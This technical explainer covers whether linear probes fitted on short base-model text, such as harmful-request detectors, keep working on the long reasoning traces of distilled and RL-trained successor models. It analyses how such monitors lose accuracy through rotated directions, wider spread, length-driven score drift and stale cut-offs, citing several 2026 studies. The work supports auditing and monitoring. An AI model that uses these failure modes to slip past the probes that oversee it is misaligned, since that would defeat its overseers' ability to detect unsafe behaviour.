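# Reading Long Reasoning Traces with Probes Fitted on Short Base-Model Text

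## What does it mean to read a reasoning trace with a base-model probe?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers usually fit these probes on short texts, and often on a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A reasoning model starts as a base model and then goes through more training. Before it answers, it writes out its working, often at great length, and this working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Reading a trace with a base-model probe means applying the probe, unchanged, to the numbers the reasoning model computes along its trace. This sometimes fails, and a failure has more than one possible cause.

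### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation is a vector x with 4,096 dimensions. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the same word gets different activations in different contexts.

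A linear probe turns the vector into a score:

score = w·x + b

The vector w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The simplest way to get w is to average the activations of texts that have the concept, average those of texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the concept direction, and a text scores high if its activation lies far along it. The other common way is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels, with a penalty on large weights. A score of zero then means a probability of one half. After fitting, w and b stay fixed, and together they contain a few thousand numbers.

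*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a typical example. It uses XSTest, a public test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. By design, both classes contain the same alarming words, so the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos ran each prompt through a base model, averaged the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. Tsatsos then tested the probe on held-out groups of prompts, each with its own alarming words.

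Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On four base models, Tsatsos's probes reached between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text of the prompt, so the probes were detecting something beyond vocabulary. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe with a high AUROC can still need a new cut-off before anyone can use it to flag unsafe text.

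Averaging over the last eight tokens is one way of pooling, which means combining many per-token scores into one score for a whole text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its basic linear probe by averaging over every token. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging. The choice of pooling rule matters much more for a text of 5,000 tokens than for a question of a dozen words, because in the longer text the concept may be present in only a single sentence.

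### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

Developers can turn a base model into a reasoning model in several ways, which change the model and its writing differently.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the output they want and train the model to reproduce them. The learning works as it did in pretraining, only on chosen text. Reasoning RL (reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers) needs no examples of good working. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure in detail. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward r, and training then used its advantage,

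A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

so that an attempt became more likely if it beat its siblings and less likely if it did worse. The reward covered the correctness of the answer and a required layout, with the working placed between an opening and a closing marker. It did not touch the content of the working, and so the length and style of the trace are by-products of whatever led to correct answers.

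DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, first applied this directly to its base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. This approach is called zero-RL, and it produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and late in the run the developers raised the limit on a single response from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

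The released DeepSeek-R1 was trained in more stages. According to the reconstruction in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), DeepSeek-AI used an intermediate model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set and ran reinforcement learning again. The last method is distillation, which means fine-tuning a base model on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. DeepSeek-AI made its small reasoning models this way, from Qwen and Llama base models and about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. These models had no reinforcement learning stage of their own.

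The traces themselves are easier to show than to describe. Here is an invented one, far shorter than most, for the question of how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5:

> We need the integers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 100/5 = 20 multiples of 5, so 53. Wait, I counted the multiples of 15 twice. There are 6 of those, so 53 − 6 = 47. Hmm, below 100, so 100 itself doesn't count. That makes 19 multiples of 5, not 20. 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Let me check another way. Each block of 15 has seven such numbers: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15. Six blocks take us to 90, which gives 42. Then 93, 95, 96, 99. That's 46 again. OK.

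Marjanović and colleagues found much the same order in DeepSeek-R1's real traces. The model states the problem, breaks it down to reach an interim answer, and then rechecks that answer, usually several times, before giving a final one. Rechecking accounts for most of the length, and phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where it starts.

### Why people reuse old probes

People use a base-model probe on a reasoning model to save the work of fitting a new one. Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months, a chat model and a distilled reasoning model. Fitting new probes for each successor means collecting labelled data and activations again for every concept an auditor cares about.

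An auditor who kept the old labelled prompts can run them through the new model and refit the probe without labelling anything new, as Tsatsos does for comparison. But this gives another probe fitted on short prompts. The natural training data for reading traces are traces with labels inside them, which are hard to get. In the invented trace, the model reaches 53, then 47, then 46. The final answer is right, so the easy label for the whole text is "correct". A probe for "the model has just made a mistake" needs labels on the sentences with 53 and 47, and someone has to read the trace closely to supply them. Marking every spot where the model writes "wait" would be easier, but a probe fitted that way may detect the word instead of the mistake.

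Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show a limitation of standard probes, which are trained on an easily obtained label, whether the final answer was correct. A wrong answer can mean that the problem was beyond the model, that another attempt would have succeeded, or that one bad step ruined a sound trace, and the label does not distinguish these cases. On incorrect traces from a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of this kind missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the trace unrecoverable.

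Traces also take a lot of storage. At 16 bits per number, the activations of a 5,000-token trace at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 41 megabytes, while a single vector averaged over eight tokens takes 8 kilobytes. Kramár and colleagues, who build probes to catch misuse of Google's Gemini models, report that training on long inputs costs over ten times as much as training on short ones, for similar results.

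The reason to use a probe, even though the trace is in plain words, is that the words may become a less reliable guide. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites pre-release tests indicating that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are getting weaker.

### Three changes at once

Pointing a base-model probe at a reasoning trace changes the weights, the length and the wording together.

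Post-training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so the same text can produce different activations in the base model and the post-trained model. The size of the difference depends on the post-training method, and distillation on hundreds of thousands of traces from another model is a heavy intervention.

An XSTest prompt is a single short question, so eight tokens cover most of it, but they cover only a tiny part of a reasoning trace. In *TRACE* (2026), a paper on scoring written reasoning, average trace length ranged from 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

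The wording also differs, by an amount that again depends on the training route. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word "wait" in the mathematical working of many open models. Where the base model did not already use the word, zero-RL almost never introduced it. Its rate stayed below 0.05 per thousand tokens in 17 of 18 runs, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning on traces introduced it in 13 of 14 models, at a median of 3.54 per thousand tokens, or about 18 in a trace of 5,000 tokens. So a distilled model's traces can sound unlike anything in a set of short prompts, while a zero-RL model may write something closer to an ordinary worked solution. Base models also vary. Some recent ones had reasoning material in their training data, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base writes "wait" about five times per thousand tokens before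 any post-training.

If the probe then fails, the remedy depends on which of these changes caused the failure. If the new weights represent the concept differently, so that the probe no longer detects it, every release needs its own probe. If the failure comes only from the text, an auditor could fit one better probe on the base model, using longer texts, texts worded like traces, or a different pooling rule, and reuse it for later releases.

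Two definitions keep the causes apart. Model change is the difference in activations caused by changed weights when the text is held fixed. Text shift is the difference in activations caused by changed text when the model is held fixed, and it covers both length and wording. Write B(short) for the base model's average activation over the short texts, B(trace) for its average over the traces, and R(trace) for the reasoning model's average over the same traces. Then

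R(trace) − B(short) = [R(trace) − B(trace)] + [B(trace) − B(short)]

where the first bracket is model change and the second is text shift. The split is exact, but there is another one. It is equally possible to go through R(short), the reasoning model's average on the short texts, and measure model change there. The two measurements of model change need not agree, since training on traces might alter what a model computes deep into a trace and leave its handling of a one-line question nearly as it was.

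Most existing experiments change one thing at a time. Tsatsos kept the short prompts and swapped the base model for its distilled successor, and the probes' AUROC on XSTest barely changed. Kramár and colleagues kept the model and lengthened the input, and probes fitted on short inputs did badly. Together, these results weakly suggest that text shift is the problem, but neither experiment applied a base-model probe to a reasoning trace. Separating the causes in that setting requires running the same traces through both models.

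Any such test also needs a ceiling, and the natural choice is a probe refitted on the target model and text. Without it, a low score for the old probe is ambiguous, because the probe may have missed information that was there or there may have been little for any linear probe to find. The second explanation is plausible for traces, since *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found linear probes near chance at predicting a model's final answer from arbitrary points in its trace.

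## In what ways can a fixed linear probe stop working?

After fitting, w and b never change, so when a probe gets worse, the cause must be in the activations. Only the part of an activation x along w affects the score, because the part perpendicular to w adds exactly zero to w·x. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means that only one dimension out of 4,096 matters. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the rest the probe-invisible subspace, and activations can move any distance within it without changing a single score. This leaves two groups of numbers on a line, one for the texts that have the concept (the positives) and one for the texts that lack it (the negatives).

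### The separation a fixed probe keeps

Let μ1 be the average activation of the positives and μ0 that of the negatives. Their average scores are w·μ1 + b and w·μ0 + b, so the gap between the two is w·(μ1 − μ0), and b cancels. How much this gap is worth depends on how widely the scores scatter within each class. The covariance matrix Σ records how activations vary around their class average, in all directions at once. The variance of the scores within a class is then wᵀΣw, and the square root of that is their spread. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the class separation:

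d' = w·(μ1 − μ0) / sqrt(wᵀΣw)

Making w ten times longer multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of d' by ten, so d' depends only on w's direction. The measure comes from signal detection theory, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account of it.

To get from d' to AUROC, draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. If the scores in both classes follow a normal distribution with spread σ, the difference is normal too. Its average is d'σ, and its spread is σ√2, because the two variances add. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

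AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Read backwards, an AUROC of 0.90 means a d' of about 1.81. An AUROC of 0.95 needs 2.33 and 0.99 needs 3.29, so small differences in AUROC near the top of the scale stand for large differences in separation. If the two classes scatter by different amounts, the formula still works with Σ as the average of their two covariances, provided the scores are roughly normal.

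### What each kind of movement costs

Suppose a probe starts at an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores are measured in units of their original spread, with the negatives averaging 0 and the positives 1.81. Flagging texts requires a cut-off. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* shows that the midpoint, here 0.91, is the best choice when positives and negatives are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. At that cut-off, the probe catches 82% of the positives and wrongly flags 18% of the negatives.

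The table shows how changes in the activations affect this probe when w is fixed. The last column gives the share of positives caught after the cut-off is reset to flag 5% of the negatives. The midpoint between the classes is unchanged in every row except the last.

| What changes | d' | AUROC | Caught / wrongly flagged at the old cut-off | Caught at a new cut-off with 5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
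| Nothing | 1.81 | 0.90 | 82% / 18% | 57% |
| Class difference rotates 30° away from w | 1.57 | 0.87 | 78% / 22% | 47% |
| Variance along w doubles | 1.28 | 0.82 | 74% / 26% | 36% |
| Class difference halves | 0.91 | 0.74 | 67% / 33% | 23% |
| Class difference reverses | −1.81 | 0.10 | 18% / 82% | under 1% |
| Both classes move up by 1.5 spreads | 1.81 | 0.90 | 99% / 72% | 57% |

The rotation row assumes that each class is a round cloud, with the same spread in every direction, and that w points straight along the class difference μ1 − μ0. If the class difference then turns by an angle θ and keeps its length, the gap along w is multiplied by cos θ while the spread stays the same, so d' is also multiplied by cos θ. At 30° that factor is 0.87, which lowers d' from 1.81 to 1.57. A 15° rotation lowers d' by only about 3%, a 60° rotation halves it, and at 90° the probe performs at chance.

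A larger spread does its damage without moving either class average. Individual texts land further from their average along w, and the two groups overlap more. This matters for fitted probes in particular, because fitting tends to choose a w along which the training texts scatter little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much is at stake. In three chat models they compared the plain difference of class averages with directions adjusted for the covariance, the full adjustment being

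w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

which tilts w away from directions where texts of the same class vary a lot. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best adjusted directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the plain difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. No direction of the same length gives a wider gap between the class averages than the plain difference does. The adjusted directions pointed well away from it (cosines of 0.25 to 0.46) and gave up more than half of that gap, but they gained more from the smaller spread.

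Activations that scatter little in some direction on the training texts may scatter more on other texts. Tsatsos fitted probes on 450 prompts in spaces of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. That few prompts, split into two classes, can vary within their classes in at most 448 directions. Sadeghi and Becker show that, with too few texts, pushing the covariance adjustment to its limit turns w towards the part of the class difference that lies in the directions without within-class variation. Longer or differently worded text may vary a lot in those directions, so a probe can lose accuracy on it even if both class averages stay the same.

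The class difference can also shrink. Averaging over a long text shrinks it when the concept appears in only one sentence, because the other tokens dilute the signal. In the extreme case the difference changes sign, as researchers have observed in long conversations, and the probe then ranks texts backwards. A probe with an AUROC of 0.10 separates the classes as well as one with 0.90, but only someone who knows that the sign has flipped can use it.

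### Why an angle between directions says little

The same rotation of the concept direction can go with very different losses for a fixed probe, so measuring the angle is not enough. In the earlier example, the class difference along w is 1.81. Suppose that component stays the same and a new component of 1.05 appears perpendicular to w. The class difference has then turned by 30°, but the old probe's scores are unchanged and its AUROC is still 0.90. A probe refitted on the new activations would reach 0.93, so the old probe misses only the improvement. The cosine rule still holds, but it gives the share of the new separation that the old probe captures, and the new separation is larger than the original.

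Real clouds are also not round. A more general version of the rule removes that assumption. Let D be the separation that the best possible linear probe would get on the new activations:

D = sqrt((μ1 − μ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0))

The fixed probe gets d' = D cos φ, where D is the d' of the best linear probe and φ is the angle between the two probes after rescaling the space so that the class clouds are round. If D has dropped, the concept has become harder for any linear probe to read, and refitting won't recover the loss. If D is intact but cos φ has dropped, the old w points the wrong way, either because the class difference changed direction or because the spread along w grew. The information is still there, so refitting can recover it. The d' of a refitted probe estimates D.

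Lee and Kondor's theory contains an extreme case of the second kind. They prove that two models with identical outputs can still have different final-layer activations, related by an invertible linear map A plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the old probe w gives the new activations Ax a score of w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, which is the score the probe Aᵀw would have given the old activations. Aᵀw could be useless as a probe, but a refitted probe would reproduce the original scores exactly.

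The cosine between two concept directions can be misleading because it is a sum over coordinates, and in transformer models a handful of coordinates hold values far larger than the rest. For example, two directions might each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60°) when measured on their ordinary coordinates. If both also have one extra coordinate with the value 3, the cosine becomes (0.5 + 9)/(1 + 9) = 0.95, and two fairly different directions look almost the same.

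In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few coordinates can dominate cosine similarity in four early language models. In one layer of XLNet, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of it. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation corrected the problem. Newer models have a related problem. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), certain tokens in Qwen3-4B acquire enormous activations that point in nearly the same direction whatever the input. A researcher could therefore learn almost nothing about the texts or the concept from a cosine near 1 between two such activations.

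Giant coordinates can make a cosine too low as well as too high. Tsatsos estimated the harmful-request direction in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and in its distilled successor eight times, using largely overlapping sets of prompts. The raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, but dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave 0.82 with a margin of 0.007. Even the corrected cos θ was a poor predictor, since the old probes generally kept more of the separation in the distilled models than it allows. Tsatsos takes this as a sign that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe.

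### When the ranking survives and the cut-off does not

In the last row of the table, both classes have moved up by 1.5 spreads while the cut-off stayed at 0.91. This shift leaves d' and AUROC unchanged but makes the monitor useless, because the probe now flags 72% of the negatives along with 99% of the positives. If both classes moved down by the same amount instead, the probe would catch only 28% of the positives.

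AUROC does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount, because their order stays the same. But a cut-off chosen on an earlier dataset is then out of date. Stanislaw and Todorov treat distinguishing sensitivity (how well the scores separate the classes) from response bias (where the cut-off falls) as the main contribution of signal detection theory to psychology. In their medical example, the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. People found this disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that the radiologists disagreed partly because they used different cut-offs.

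A probe can fail in two ways. In a ranking failure, the scores of positives and negatives overlap more than before, and no cut-off can fix that. In a threshold failure, which is much easier to repair, the ranking is still good and only b is wrong. Landy points out that shifting the scores and the cut-off together changes none of the rates, so shifting the cut-off by the same amount as the scores is enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means re-estimating b and keeping the 4,096 weights.

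Recalibrating the threshold requires some data from the new setting, preferably labelled. An easy method is to collect ordinary texts that almost certainly lack the concept, score them, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This sets the false-positive rate at about 5% but doesn't show how the scores of the positives have changed. If they have moved less than those of the negatives, or the two classes overlap more, the probe can have the right false-positive rate and still miss most of the positives.

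The clean separation between the two failures also depends on the shift being the same for every text, and I doubt that it is for reasoning traces. If scores drift upwards as a trace gets longer, traces of different lengths have different shifts, which adds to the spread of scores. If the shifts have a standard deviation equal to the original spread, the variance along w doubles and AUROC falls to 0.82, as in the table. Separate cut-offs for short, medium and long traces would recover most of the loss.

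Drift is worse when it correlates with the label. If only the negatives' scores rise by 1.5 standard deviations, AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.59. If only the positives' scores rise by that much, AUROC increases to 0.99, but only because the probe is now detecting long texts.

### New weights and new text can cause the same failure

In the formula for d', μ1, μ0 and Σ, unlike w, depend on which model computed the activations and which texts it was given. A different model or different texts can rotate the class difference, widen the spread or shift both classes. The formula does not distinguish between these two causes. Experiments that change only the model or only the texts confirm that either change can cause both kinds of failure.

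A fixed probe can fail when the model's weights change, even if the prompts stay the same. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on six chat models, fine-tuned the models further, and ran the same prompts again. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the unchanged probes had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995, but with the old cut-off their accuracy was 0.60 or less in 49 of the 72. Accuracy was lower the further the scores had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Resetting the cut-off using only harmless prompts gave accuracies between 0.45 and 0.97. In this study, changed weights mostly caused threshold failures, but they also damaged the ranking in the cases with the lowest AUROCs, which were well below the AUROC of around 0.95 for probes on the original models.

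After distillation, Tsatsos saw a milder version on OR-Bench, a second public test set that mixes toxic requests with benign ones that sound harmful. At their default cut-off, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although their AUROC had changed by no more than 0.042.

A probe's cut-off can also stop working when the text changes but the model stays the same. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, used a difference-of-averages direction to detect violations of written rules in 20 regulatory areas, all in the same small Llama model. A direction from one area worked almost as well in another, with an average AUROC of 0.943 against 0.952 in its own area. The cut-offs transferred poorly. One that wrongly flagged 5% of cases in its own area wrongly flagged 7% in another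 for the median pair of areas, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. Lee and colleagues produced the same pattern by changing the model's weights.

Text alone can wreck the ranking as well:

- The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) scored between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test and between 0.701 and 0.860 on a set of matched prompts. In terms of d', that is a fall from around 4 to somewhere between 0.7 and 1.5. Choosing a new cut-off on labelled matched prompts did not rescue them.
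- In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes fitted on medical questions in textbook language lost 0.095 of AUROC on average when the questions came in three other styles.
- Sadhu and colleagues also built directions from safety data and tried them on compliance data, and the other way round. They got 0.55 and 0.48, which is guessing.

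The two kinds of failure can also occur together. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but with the same base models it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench. Resetting the cut-off would have only partly helped, because the probes' AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.669 to 0.840, lower than on XSTest.

An auditor can identify a probe's type of geometric failure from the mean and spread of each class's scores, plus a refitted probe. This is enough to tell whether a new cut-off would fix the probe, but not whether the model's weights or the text caused the failure.

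The same ambiguity affects the claim that training has "moved" a concept's direction, because a direction depends on the texts used to compute its two averages as well as on the model. Sadeghi and Becker changed no weights, but when they cut their reviews from 120 words to 24 and added a closing phrase, the sentiment direction changed and they had to estimate it again. A 40° angle between a direction estimated from short prompts in a base model and one estimated from traces in a reasoning model is therefore very little evidence about the effect of training. Some or all of that angle might appear between short prompts and traces in the base model alone.

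An angle between the base model's direction and a successor's can be attributed to the weights only if both models read identical tokens. Tsatsos therefore gave every model the raw prompt, without the special markers that normally surround a user's message to a chat or reasoning model, because the markers would have caused part of the measured rotation. Using identical text reduces sampling noise but does not eliminate it, because 450 prompts give only an estimate of each average. To check its effect, Tsatsos split the prompts into random halves 200 times and corrected for the disagreement between the halves, which changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

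## Does reasoning training move the directions a base-model probe uses?

Distillation moves the directions a base-model probe uses. In the most direct test so far, it rotated the direction for harmful requests by 30° to 35°, but the old probes ranked prompts almost as well on the distilled models as on the base models. The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to judge, because the studies of it either used models that had barely changed or did not test the old probe. All of these experiments use short text and run the same prompts before and after training, so any difference in activations comes from the change in the model.

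### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos ran XSTest's 450 prompts through four base models and two successors of each, DeepSeek-AI's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's chat model.

For the held-out tests, Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups and scored a probe on each group in turn, after training it and choosing the layer on the other seven. Tsatsos then applied the probe unchanged to the successors, rescaling each coordinate with the base model's figures. Tsatsos also fitted a new probe on each successor with the same prompts, to serve as a ceiling.

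| Base model | Old probe on base model | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: refitted probe | Distilled: rotation | Chat: old probe | Chat: refitted probe | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
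| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The rotation columns give the angle between the base model's safety direction (the concept direction from safe to unsafe prompts) and the successor's. Distillation changed the old probe's AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.010, and the angle did not predict the size or sign of the change. Refitting the probe would have raised AUROC by at most 0.033.

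The old probes held up partly because the concept became easier to read. In all eight successors, a refitted probe did better than the old probe had done on the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs imply that the best available separation grew by about 11% under distillation. The old probe captured 88% of this larger separation, so it did only slightly worse than on the base model. Rotation therefore reduced the old probes' performance, but the distilled models' cleaner separation made up for most of the loss.

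A small loss is still possible. The 95% intervals for the distilled models reach down to −0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.034 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they are too narrow because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. Averages can also hide larger losses on some kinds of prompt. When Tsatsos fixed a single layer per model, the Llama probe lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy.

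The old probes also transferred on the second test set, OR-Bench, where distillation changed their AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.042. But they were weak there even before distillation, so there was little signal for it to remove. A classifier that used only the words got 0.640, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe beat it by only 0.03. The probes separated toxic requests from ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998, but did poorly when the benign requests also sounded dangerous.

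False alarms on those benign requests rose after distillation, so the cut-offs transferred less well than the ranking. An auditor who reuses a base-model probe on a distilled model will probably need to set a new cut-off.

### A rotation of nearly everything

Distillation turned unrelated directions by about as much as the concept direction, so the 30° rotation doesn't show that it damaged the concept in particular. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of these labels were arbitrary, one for each way to divide eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three were whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first word, and whether it is longer than the median.

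In three of the four families, the safety direction rotated more than any of the 35 arbitrary directions, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it rotated less than all of them. The margins were small, about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation apparently rotates much of the activation space, so a 30° angle alone is not evidence that training specifically changed how the model represents harm.

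The probes also lost less separation than the size of the rotation suggests. By the cosine rule, the old probe should keep 82% to 86% of the new separation at these angles. On the distilled models it kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, in the order of the table.

Tsatsos's explanation, that the probe ignores part of the rotation, is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval around the surplus excludes zero only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in two of the four chat models the probe kept less than cos θ. In practice, the results do support testing an old probe directly instead of measuring an angle.

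### Reinforcement learning without distillation

Distilled models have no reinforcement learning stage, so they can't show how reasoning RL affects a probe. Tsatsos tried to measure this effect in a preliminary run with checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained from base models by reinforcement learning alone.

RL training hardly changed these models' activations. On XSTest, the average cosine between a prompt's activation in the base model and in the RL model was at least 0.9998, against 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The distance between the two activations was about 1% of their length. The safety direction turned by less than 3°, and the old probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

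Tsatsos left this run out of the main results because a model that has barely changed can't test whether a probe survives change. The run is also less well documented than the rest of the work, and Tsatsos did not note which of three available checkpoints it used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zero-RL trains on problems with checkable answers, usually mathematics, and XSTest contains no mathematics, so the models may have changed more on the kind of text they were trained on. Zero-RL can raise mathematical accuracy a great deal, so a model can change little on safety prompts and still gain a lot of ability.

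Another difficulty is that two training runs differ somewhat even with the same recipe. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked how large a change must be to exceed that noise. They used a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that breaks an activation into many separate features, and recorded which features in one layer of Qwen3-1.7B tend to fire together with which features in a later layer. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and measured how much these sets differed between models, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing shared).

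After 29 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the models were 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base model. Fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 away from each other. The difference between reruns was therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of training, but the rest of the effect was real, and the result also held on Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure, the RL models were no further from the base model (0.034 to 0.039) than from each other (0.035 to 0.039).

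Chen and colleagues describe this as a failure to detect a change and don't claim that RL changed nothing. The RL models did get better at their task, calling software functions correctly. The training was light, the main model was small, and the test text was general prose. Chen and colleagues also prove that four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect looks, because a base model no different from another run would still be the odd one out among the five models one time in five. A later batch of 20 fine-tuning runs, all clearly different from the base model, brought the p-value down to 1/21.

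The probe experiments have no comparable reruns. Each of Tsatsos's distilled models comes from a single run, so nobody knows whether a second distillation of Llama-3.1-8B would also rotate the safety direction by 35°, or rotate it towards the same place.

Counting changed weights hasn't helped, because the counts don't measure how far a direction turned. Tsatsos cites Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that RL updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that supervised fine-tuning and RL modify a comparable proportion.

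*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports the only result that points to a large rotation under RL. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used for DeepSeek-R1. The 400 short prompts were half mathematics problems and half trivia questions, roughly matched for length, and the activations came from the last token of each. The direction from trivia to mathematics had an average cosine of 0.453 between the two models, an angle of about 63°. The direction barely changed in the first layers, but the cosine fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. A probe refitted on the RL model still reached an AUROC of 1.00.

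This looks like a flat contradiction of Tsatsos's preliminary run, but the two results are hard to compare:

- Nabi used raw cosines, which a few giant coordinates can distort.
- The "before" and "after" models may differ by more than reinforcement learning. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, which covers a checkpoint of almost the same name, gives Qwen3-0.6B as the starting point. Qwen had already post-trained that model, and publishes the purely pretrained version separately. If Nabi compared against the pretrained version, the 63° includes all of Qwen's own post-training. If Nabi compared against Qwen3-0.6B itself, the starting model was not a base model.
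- The concept was very easy. A classifier that counted words reached 0.991 without looking at any activations.

Nabi also never scored the old probe on the RL model, and with classes this far apart it might still have worked. Suppose the separation d' was 8 and each class was spread equally in every direction. A cosine of 0.453 would cut the old probe's d' to 3.6, which still gives an AUROC of 0.995. If d' was 5, the refitted probe would score above 0.999, but the old one would fall to 0.945. The published figures don't distinguish these cases.

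### Fine-tuning that does break probes

Tsatsos's good result may be partly due to the choice of concept. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the same probes again without refitting them. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and random seed.

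Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of those combinations. This is mildly reassuring about Tsatsos's 32B models, which had to run at 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Duan used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, and the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC in 43% of cases. In 14% of cases, AUROC ended up below 0.70.

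Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. Tsatsos tested XSTest, the concept whose probes were least likely to lose that much.

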